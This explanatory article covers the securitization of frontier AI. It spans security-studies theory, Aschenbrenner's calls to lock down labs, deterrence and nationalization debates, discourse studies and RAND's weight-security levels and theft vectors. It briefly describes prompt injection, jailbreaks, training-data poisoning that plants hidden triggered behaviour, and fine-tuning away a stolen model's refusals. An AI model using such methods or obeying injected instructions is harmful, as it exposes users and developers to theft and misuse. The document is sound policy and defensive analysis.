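# Securitization of Frontier AI: Protecting Model Weights and Training Infrastructure from Theft

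## What securitization means and what is to be protected

In AI policy, securitization means treating frontier AI as a matter of national security. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much securitization policy concerns theft. Rival states and criminal groups want a small number of the developers' digital assets, above all model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Governments, research institutes and some developers want these assets guarded roughly as a defence contractor guards weapon designs.

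Scholars of international relations used the word "securitization" before writers on AI policy did. They use it for the process by which a subject comes to be treated as a security threat, which they can study without endorsing. Writers on AI policy use it for the same process, but also for a programme of protecting AI developers to the standard of national-security assets. The financial term, for pooling loans into tradable securities, is unrelated.

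### The concept in security studies

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and their approach is called the Copenhagen School. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field by Thierry Balzacq and colleagues, describes the theory's parts. A securitizing actor, typically a political leader or senior official, presents something as a threat to the existence of a valued "referent object", such as a state, an economy or a way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. For these theorists, an issue becomes a security issue because an actor and an audience agree to treat it as one, not because it is dangerous. They borrow the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language, where it means an utterance that performs an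 action, such as a promise.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) places issues on a scale from non-political to politicized to securitized. Governments make policy on politicized issues under the normal rules, and the public can argue about it. Securitized issues are handled outside those rules. A speech alone is only an attempt at securitization. Under the strict Copenhagen test, as Floyd reports it in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, securitization succeeds only if someone names a threat to survival, emergency action follows, and the break with the usual rules changes relations between states or other political bodies.

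Securitization theory's weak point is its account of the audience. The Copenhagen School made the audience's acceptance essential but did not settle who the audience is or how an observer could tell that it has accepted. Balzacq and colleagues review proposed solutions. One scholar suggests looking for a change in policy, though policies change by degrees and it is unclear how much change is enough. Another distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair lacked the British public's support for invading Iraq but had the agreement he needed from Parliament.

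This distinction matters for AI, where few people can judge the technical claims and the audience that counts may be a legislative committee or a few agency heads. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), predicts that abstract claims about the threat from AGI will meet little resistance, because hardly anyone has direct experience that contradicts them. Security agencies can also control the story by classifying the relevant information. The paper deduces this from the theory and does not measure anyone's opinion.

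A second group of scholars, the Paris School, studies bureaucratic practice more than speeches. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the Copenhagen view a "logic of exception" and contrasts it with a "logic of routine". Didier Bigo, the central figure on the routine side, holds that security consists largely of mundane decisions by bureaucrats and security professionals, in which technology is prominent, and that these practices spread a sense of unease. Bourbeau argues that scholars who study only declarations miss the slow build-up between them, and that those who study only routine cannot explain turning points or say which bureaucratic practices count as security. He suggests that the two logics can work in sequence. A declaration may start the process and routine then entrench it, or routine may come first and a declaration later legitimize it.

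The two schools can disagree about whether an AI security measure counts as securitization. Suppose a developer encrypts its weights, screens its staff and logs every access, all under its own policy. The Copenhagen School would not call this securitization, because the developer broke no political rule and did not need to persuade an audience. A Paris School scholar would say the process was well under way. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, finds a similar gap in securitization theory, which it says explains why AI reached the security agenda but gives limited insight into how institutions turn a declared threat into rules. Those rules differ by place. In China, according to the paper, the state treats such threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and regulates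 comprehensively from the centre.

### The programme in AI policy

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, offers a working definition for the second sense in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He describes a spectrum with the Manhattan Project at one end, computers and the internet at the other, and energy production somewhere between. AI moves towards the Manhattan Project end whenever decisions about its development or use pass from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security establishment. Everyday usage is looser. t6aguirre, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers both the declaration and the programme by explaining the term as framing frontier AI development as a major security threat that requires top cybersecurity and people with defence experience.

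The programme also has an administrative side. RAND, the American research organization whose five security levels have become the usual standard for protecting weights, has compared options for governing frontier AI security, none of which requires a declared emergency. They include a government scheme that authorizes developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies firms, and self-regulation supported by shared intelligence.

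One can therefore want strong protection for weights and still object to securitization in the scholars' sense. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, takes roughly this position. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants security attention in some respects, but objects that a narrow group increasingly decides who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see. It lists several signs of the shift, including the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute and officials' habit of calling models "capabilities".

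Leicht raises similar objections. Officials can dismiss outside experts by saying that they have not seen the secret capabilities, and the arrangement is very hard to undo once information is classified and contracts are signed. He also notes that established developers gain a barrier against newcomers, defence suppliers gain contracts, and safety advocates gain a message that a Republican administration may listen to. These incentives are a reason to check the claims, but they do not disprove the threat.

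*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the use of national security as an argument against regulating AI. It argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they turn choices with several legitimate answers into yes-or-no questions of survival. Framing AI as a national security issue can therefore loosen the rules on developers as well as tighten them.

How far securitization has gone depends on when one asks. In 2025 Leicht could still argue that the United States was not securitizing AI very much. He saw no large military programme, and he noted that President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, in almost entirely civilian terms. Leicht's later essay *Locked Down* describes American officials considering restricting open models, limiting frontier access to trusted partners and moving control of AI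 policy towards the intelligence agencies. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models on national-security grounds.

### Model weights

A language model uses arithmetic to predict the next piece of text. It turns the user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them in many successive layers to produce the prediction. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the predictions are good, and the result is a set of files. A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours.

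Protecting model weights can involve physical security. *The classified frontier* (2026), a blog article, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed officers. The files had to be carried in because the laboratory's Venado supercomputer runs on a classified network with no outside connection.

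Ordinary customers never receive the weight files. They send text to the developer's servers and get an answer back, which gives the developer two layers of safeguards. The first is in the weights, because the model was trained to refuse certain requests. The second is on the servers, where the developer uses software to screen requests and answers, logs what each account does, and can close accounts. A thief who runs the weights on other machines escapes the server layer.

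A stolen weights file includes the model's trained refusals, but they are not hard to remove. *Winning Non-Trivial Project*, a security proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2023 demonstration by Lermen and colleagues on Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. They removed its restraints quickly and cheaply by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. Llama 2 is far weaker than today's frontier models, but the method requires only the ability to change the weights, which anyone with the file has. To run a large model, the thief also needs enough specialized chips and skilled engineers, which is a real obstacle for a small gang but a minor one for a large state.

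A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but stolen weights keep working whatever the developer does to its own copy. The developer may not notice the theft for some time, because the original is still in place. Meanwhile, the thief can make more copies at almost no cost, and no court or agency could confirm that every one had been deleted. Newer models will erode the stolen model's commercial value, but it can still do any harm it could do when it was stolen.

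Defenders must therefore stop the copying beforehand, or persuade the thief not to try. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do, and the experts placed a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage among the ten most important items. Under such a strategy, the government would commit in advance to consequences such as sanctions. Gekker and colleagues warn that the government can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public, and that adversaries learn what is worth stealing from an announcement that certain assets are strategic. Some of these authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that several of their recommendations could enlarge its market, but they do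 not name the deterrence proposal as one of them.

### The other assets

Weights are the asset most people have in mind, but a frontier developer has others. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and research results that make training cheaper or models better. The developer's code runs training and serves the finished model. Its training data include material it has licensed, commissioned or collected from users. The training cluster is the data centre, with its chips, network, power and cooling. Deployment systems are the servers and accounts through which customers reach the model.

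Security engineers consider three properties of any such asset. Confidentiality means only authorized people can read or copy it, integrity means nobody has changed it without authority, and availability means authorized people can use it when they need it.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No outsider obtains a copy | Nobody alters the numbers, for instance to add a hidden behaviour that a secret cue sets off | The developer can load the weights, from a backup if need be |
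| Algorithmic secrets | Rivals do not learn the methods | Nobody falsifies results or research notes | Researchers can still find and use the work after a colleague leaves |
| Code | The source stays private | Every change comes from an authorized engineer | Engineers can reach the code and build from it |
| Training data | Private and licensed material stays inside | Nobody slips in false or harmful examples | The data are complete and readable when a training run starts |
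| Training cluster | Outsiders cannot observe what the chips process | Hardware and its built-in software do only what the operator intends | Power, cooling, chips and network keep running |
| Deployment systems | Customers' conversations stay private | Customers get the intended model, with its safeguards on | The service stays up |

Most of the policy debate concerns the confidentiality of weights and gives less attention to availability and integrity. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) relays findings from an April 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, including attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. That figure is for a hypothetical attack. The article also mentions Chinese-made parts that could give an attacker a way in. Paralysing a data centre threatens availability, while compromised parts mainly threaten integrity, and neither requires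 the attacker to copy any weights.

The three aims can also conflict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a statement of baseline practice from an industry body of AI developers, recommends backups so that a firm can recover from tampering or loss. Each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so the brief also recommends encrypting them. It also recommends requiring two or more administrators for critical operations, so that no insider can carry them out alone.

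Encrypting model weights on disk doesn't protect them during use, because chips normally need them in readable form to calculate with them. Gekker and colleagues' experts therefore rank confidential computing highly, which uses hardware that seals off data even while the processor is working on it.

Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than files because a researcher can simply remember a method. Security measures therefore have to address who learns these secrets, who passes a background check, and who leaves for a competitor. Gekker and colleagues want government-supported vetting for staff with access to sensitive systems, and security standards for algorithmic insights alongside those for weights.

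### How this differs from AI security in general

"AI security" is a wider term with several meanings. Gekker and colleagues use it for the whole overlap between AI and cybersecurity, from guarding weights to containing AI agents that misbehave. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), by the founder of an Australian AI security company, separates three uses: protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to attack or defend other systems, and protecting frontier developers so that other states cannot steal their models. (LessWrong's automated filter rejected this post under the site's rule against machine-assisted writing, but the distinction is still useful.) The founder worries that the third use is crowding out the first. In Copenhagen terms, the referent object has changed from the technology to the companies that build it.

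The difference is easiest to see in particular attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. Prompt injection works on AI agents, which read documents and take actions for a customer. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the customer. The table describes types of incident, not particular events.

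| Incident | Asset | Attacker | Victim | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The weight files | A foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or an insider | The developer, then anyone the thief uses the model against | Encryption, joint access controls, sealed hardware |
| Poisoned training set | Training data, and through them the finished model | Anyone who can place material where the developer collects it | The developer and everyone who relies on the model | Records of where data came from, filtering, tests for hidden behaviour |
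| Jailbreak | The model's safeguards | A user with an ordinary account | Whoever suffers from what the model then helps to do | Safety training, screening of requests and answers, account monitoring |
| Prompt injection against a customer's agent | The customer's data and accounts | Anyone whose text the agent will read | The customer | Narrow permissions, human approval of risky actions |
| Leaked research method | An algorithmic secret | An employee, a rival's recruiter or a spy | The developer | Need-to-know access, vetting, trade-secret law |

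Securitization mainly aims to prevent the theft of weights and the leaking of methods. Jailbreaks and injected instructions are a separate problem, because they do not take the developer's files, and better security at the laboratory does not protect a hospital whose agent obeys a hostile email. Engineers can often patch an ordinary software flaw, but a weakness in a model may require retraining, or an organization may have to live with it. RUSI is also concerned that attention to the frontier will draw effort away from dull but necessary work such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

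The boundary with general AI security is not sharp. Poisoning usually falls under general AI security, but a state that used it to plant a hidden behaviour in a frontier model would be attacking the integrity of the same weights that a thief wants. Prompt injection crosses the boundary when the developer's own agent can read research code or reach the weights, because an attacker could then use a hidden instruction to steal them. Gekker and colleagues go further and call for threat models in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that runs it.

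Even a jailbreak can become a national-security matter. The US government used a disputed jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 as part of its case for the June 2026 restrictions. A customer can also capture some of the value of a model's weights without access to them, by collecting enough of the model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation.

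## The calls to lock down the AI laboratories

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that predicts AGI by about 2027. He had worked at OpenAI on superalignment, or controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Silicon Valley had talked for years about a "Manhattan Project" for such systems, and his essays brought the idea into the mainstream, according to Gladstone AI's report *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). By the end of 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a programme.

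### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner argues for secrecy in the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*. He concedes that in 2024 China would have gained little by stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4. He worries about the theft of a later model that can do AI research by itself. A state that stole such a model could run many copies to develop better AI and so begin what he calls an intelligence explosion, even if its own laboratories had been far behind. The United States would lose its lead and the time that lead might have given it to make the next system safe.

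He argues that algorithmic secrets need protection sooner because developers were already working out the methods on which AGI would depend. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computing power, and he estimates that this efficiency improves about threefold, or half an order of magnitude, each year. Two years of such gains are equivalent to a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years to one a hundred times larger. He guesses that American export controls on chips roughly triple the cost of computing for Chinese developers. By these estimates, leaking one year's worth of new methods would cancel the effect of the controls, assuming Chinese researchers would not find the methods themselves.

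*Situational Awareness* argues that private companies cannot hold off a determined state. It lists what hackers and intelligence services have already done with less at stake. They have broken into iPhones using only a phone number, reached a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, changed Google's source code, and copied 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best defended of the laboratories, rated its own security measures at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

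This evidence shows that states can break into well-defended organizations, but not that China had broken into an AI laboratory. Aschenbrenner bases that claim on one prosecution, of a Google engineer accused of copying AI code, and a good deal of San Francisco gossip. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China downloads all American AI research every night. A single unnamed security expert supplied the estimate that China could probably steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them. *America's Superintelligence Project* states that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory.

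Aschenbrenner proposes tightening security in two stages. Laboratories should immediately adopt the practices of secretive trading firms, whose staff rarely leak even though an hour's conversation could give away the firm's advantage. He thinks only a few dozen people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, so the laboratory could vet and monitor them. This would probably be enough against ordinary industrial espionage. Once China makes AGI its top intelligence priority, he argues, the state has to step in. He lists data centres cut off from outside networks and physically protected like military bases, researchers with clearances who work in sealed rooms built for classified material, approval by several people before anyone runs code, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA). The machines that serve the finished model would need the same protection,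 since they also hold the weights.

Aschenbrenner supports secrecy with a story from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The next year a German physicist got the same measurement wrong. With no published result to check it against, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. However, Szilard had to persuade only one reluctant man, while by Aschenbrenner's count thousands of people at the AI laboratories knew the most important secrets in 2024.

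Security measures slow research, so a laboratory that adopts them alone falls behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. He argues that a country is better off working at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and having everything stolen. His argument holds if rivals would otherwise steal everything. If they would get only some of the secrets, or would discover them anyway, the country loses the same 10 per cent of its speed for a smaller benefit.

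A later chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts that Washington will take charge of AGI around 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of laboratories, cloud providers and government rather than confiscation of the companies. Its terms would resemble those between the Pentagon and Boeing, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would work at a secure site. He thinks security alone would justify this, but he also wants a proper chain of command, because he would rather trust constitutional government than a chief executive with so much power. He considers licensing and safety standards a category error because, in an intelligence explosion, the situation would change every week and officials would have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He says his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation, although the same chapter calls the Project the only sane option.

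Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later date would weaken the case for an emergency programme more than the case for securing weights, which Aschenbrenner thinks takes years of preparation. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), relayed to general readers his warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the breakthroughs leaked.

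### Deterrence and gradual control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the same rivalry but arrives at a different policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Delaney's restatement of the argument, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a great power would fear for its survival if a rival built superintelligence alone, so it would stop the rival by force, using cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on them and their power supply. If both sides know this, neither has much to gain from racing for sole control.

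*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, asks states to keep track of high-end chips and to protect the weights of the most advanced systems from rogue actors such as terrorists, much as they control the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. Aschenbrenner worries about terrorists too, but above all he wants to keep the weights from China. A terrorist group is much easier to stop than the Chinese state, so the choice of adversary determines how much security is needed. The choice also affects stability, because deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can see roughly what the other is building and can attack it. A sealed national project would make both harder, and by the logic of MAIM it could itself provoke an attack.

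Aschenbrenner expects the state to arrive suddenly. The rival forecast, soft nationalization, has the government gaining control over private developers one measure at a time, through reporting duties, security clearances, contracts or seats on the board, while the owners keep their shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, expects three stages before any outright seizure:

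1. The government gains sight of what developers are doing, through reports and model evaluations.
2. It attaches conditions to training runs, releases and customers.
3. It draws the work into the defence system, with classified projects and priority claims on chips and power.

Seizure would raise disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law, so it becomes a serious option only if these stages fail or there is a crisis.

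A Cairo Review essay considers soft nationalization well under way in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers share safety-test results with the government. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed with the Department of War over the company's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The essay treats this as a dispute over whether the company or the state sets the limits on a model's use. Aschenbrenner's joint venture is closer to soft nationalization than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests, since he too expects private firms to work under something like defence contracts. He differs from the essay on the pace and in expecting the laboratories to merge.

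The term is too broad. Aviation and pharmaceutical companies routinely report to regulators, and nobody says the state is nationalizing them. If every reporting requirement counts as a step towards state control, the forecast is almost impossible to disprove.

### New names for the safety institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed the bodies they had set up to test frontier models. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced in February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others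 had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he still gave CAISI the job of testing models for national-security risks and assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems.

Both governments dropped the word "safety", but only the British government replaced it with "security". The American change combined a security mandate with a promise of lighter regulation, so the two are evidently compatible. However, a new name is weak evidence of a change in practice. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were taking part in voluntary evaluations with CAISI. The Cairo Review adds that the Commerce Department published, then removed, a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them.

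### Studies of the language

Two studies have tried to measure how official bodies and experts talk about AI as a security matter. For *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) collected 25 American "speech acts" from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They distinguish threat language from risk language. In threat language, speakers name an enemy, demand urgency and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. In risk language, they describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions within ordinary regulation.

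The choice between them seems to depend on who is speaking. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up to advise the president and Congress, "militarization" makes up 10.67 per cent of all codings and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In Biden's executive order, the figures are 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suspect that the party in power matters, because most of the threat documents date from Trump's first term, but they call this inconclusive. Technical organizations and experts mostly spoke of a danger to humanity. *Situational Awareness* was an exception, describing China as a threat to the "free world".

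The choice of texts explains some of this. A security commission is likely to write about armies, and its report and the executive order differ in date and purpose as well as author. The article's methods section also doesn't mention any check of whether a second reader would assign the same codes.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, by Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang, relies on word counts instead of a reader's labels. Guo and Zhang took official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and slid a window 15 words wide along them. They then scored how strongly each pair of terms x and y went together:

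NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score, normalized pointwise mutual information, is 0 when two terms occur together as often as they would by chance and 1 when they occur only together.

In the EU texts, the term closest to "safety" is "health", at 0.52. In the American texts, it is "robustness", at 0.38. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the term closest to it is "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary but regulate different things. The EU certifies a product, the United States tries to make an engineering system reliable, and China protects social order. If they are right, governments could all sign a treaty on "AI safety" while their regulators still did incompatible things.

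The American figure seems to rest on a single sentence, because "robustness" appears in only 15 windows and one use of a word is enough to fill 15. The European figure has much stronger support, with "health" in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". "Privacy" appears 72 times in the American texts and "security" only 25 times, which suggests that the texts come largely from American consumer-protection policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* gives examples of its documents but no full list, so readers cannot tell how much defence policy it includes. The choice of documents may explain why its picture of the United States is so much calmer than the one Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw from the security commission.

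The studies can show who uses which language, and that the wording of a policy is partly a matter of choice. Neither method can measure how real the threat is. The commission's report refers to China 696 times, but that count does not show whether Chinese spies have infiltrated any laboratories. It also does not show whether an audience accepted the message, which the Copenhagen School requires for securitization.

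### The race objection

An early critic of Aschenbrenner thought his language was dangerous. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects his claim to be merely describing the future. It argues that if officials believe a race with China is inevitable, they will prepare for one and so help bring it about. The essay draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states failed to eliminate threats to human survival in the twentieth century. He argued that they failed because appeals to defend the nation won out over appeals to protect humanity.

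According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let private values override its security claims. American analysts often regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalized. Each government therefore has a reason to bring its own developers closer to the state, which confirms the other's suspicion.

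The objection also holds that talk of a race crowds out regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* doubts that giving up regulation would secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. On those numbers, a country would give up permanent safeguards for an advantage of a few months. Aschenbrenner wants more state control than any licensing scheme would bring, but he dismisses ordinary regulation as too slow. A reader who accepts his premise but rejects his Project may therefore end up with neither regulation nor the Project.

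Advocates reply that the race will happen anyway and that poor security makes it more dangerous. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years leaves room to stop and fix safety problems, but that theft would cut it to one or two months, which leaves none. In *The Project*, he also proposes an offer to other countries modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. A US-led alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects. The deterrence argument of Hendrycks and colleagues counts against this proposal, because a great power that would bomb data centres to prevent a rival's monopoly is unlikely to accept a share of the benefits instead.

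Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk language to threat language, but they accept part of the opposing argument. If Washington made companies guard their weights only to keep them from China, the same security measures would also keep them from terrorists, which would make other countries safer too. A government can also require these measures without starting a crash programme to build superintelligence, which would alarm a rival far more than securing weights would.

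Much of the remaining disagreement is about why Chinese developers have stayed so close behind. Better security could have preserved the American lead if they copied American secrets. If they worked the methods out themselves or read them in published papers, it would have preserved very little of that lead while creating just as much secrecy and mistrust. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* considers which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. It rules out scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it work through a task, because a few engineers at the author's start-up built an effective version in a few months.

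Aschenbrenner expects the next algorithmic secrets to be harder to reproduce, since the leading laboratories have stopped publishing and universities no longer contribute much. But he offers no measurement of how long a secret lasts before someone else rediscovers it. The case for guarding weights depends less on how long secrets last, because training a frontier model also takes enormous computing power. A rival short of chips could know every method and still want to steal the weights.

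## RAND's five security levels for model weights

Aschenbrenner wanted security that could hold off China, but he did not work out in detail what that would take. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which RAND published just before his essays came out, gives a much fuller plan. It describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and proposes five levels of protection to match. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to tighten security as their models became more dangerous, but according to Nevo and colleagues neither had set out concrete measures. The five levels were meant to give companies and officials a common way to describe how well a model is protected, and against whom.

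### How the report was made

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and six were information-security specialists in government. The other twelve came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, company security reports, official guidance and press coverage. They listed an attack method if they found a real case where it had worked, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public.

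The researchers then asked the experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method, showed them draft scores and held workshops to debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The published scores are rounded estimates of the experts' central view, not calculated averages. When an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out, the researchers disregarded the claim.

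The report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, mainly those of large language models. One reason is that training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but anyone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per 750 words. The other reason is that weights are easier to guard than secrets an engineer can memorize, because they fill terabytes, so a defender has a chance to notice or slow down the copying.

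Dan Lahav, one of the report's six authors, had a commercial interest in the subject. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security-testing firm Irregular's page about the report, identifies him as the firm's chief executive. The report recommends that developers hire outside testers, though this is ordinary advice in the security industry.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

Nevo and colleagues sort attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines money, staff, time, skill and existing access into one scale.

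| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
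| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

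The classes describe operations, so one organization can fall into several. A criminal gang belongs in OC2 when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies and in OC3 when it spends months on one of them. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Each class's budget covers a single operation. A state that already has hacking tools doesn't have to pay for them again, so its operations are cheaper than an outsider might guess.

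Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has a login. Nevo and colleagues group the two because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the defenses needed only partly overlap.

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attacker class with the same number. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, and an SL2 system can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

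Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the measures that the researchers consider the minimum for reaching it. Each list includes every measure from the levels below. The benchmarks are expert opinion on how to reach a level, so a company can complete the list and still not have the security that the level requires.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Nevo and colleagues group their 38 attack vectors (methods of attack) into nine categories and illustrate most of them with real attacks. Few of these attacks were on AI companies, but the methods would work against them too.

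| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attackers used four zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could repair them, to spy on iPhones belonging to staff of the security company Kaspersky |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | In 2022 an attacker got into Uber by tricking staff, and got past its second login check in the same way |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians |
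| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an access token allowed more than intended |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers recovered the embedding matrices, one component of the weights, of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | The CIA placed microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up signals from a cipher machine |
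| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes at a Japanese bank in London |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Thieves reached the customer data of the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her political views, spied inside US intelligence for more than a decade |

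According to Nevo and colleagues, one open route is usually enough to compromise an organization's security, so spending more on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a developer may encrypt its weights perfectly and still lose them because a researcher left a temporary copy on a test server.

Human intelligence may be easier than people expect, because recruiters can hide who they work for and choose a story that suits the employee. They might tell someone who believes AI companies should be more open that the files are going to transparency campaigners, or tell someone who wants AI progress to slow down that the theft will help slow it.

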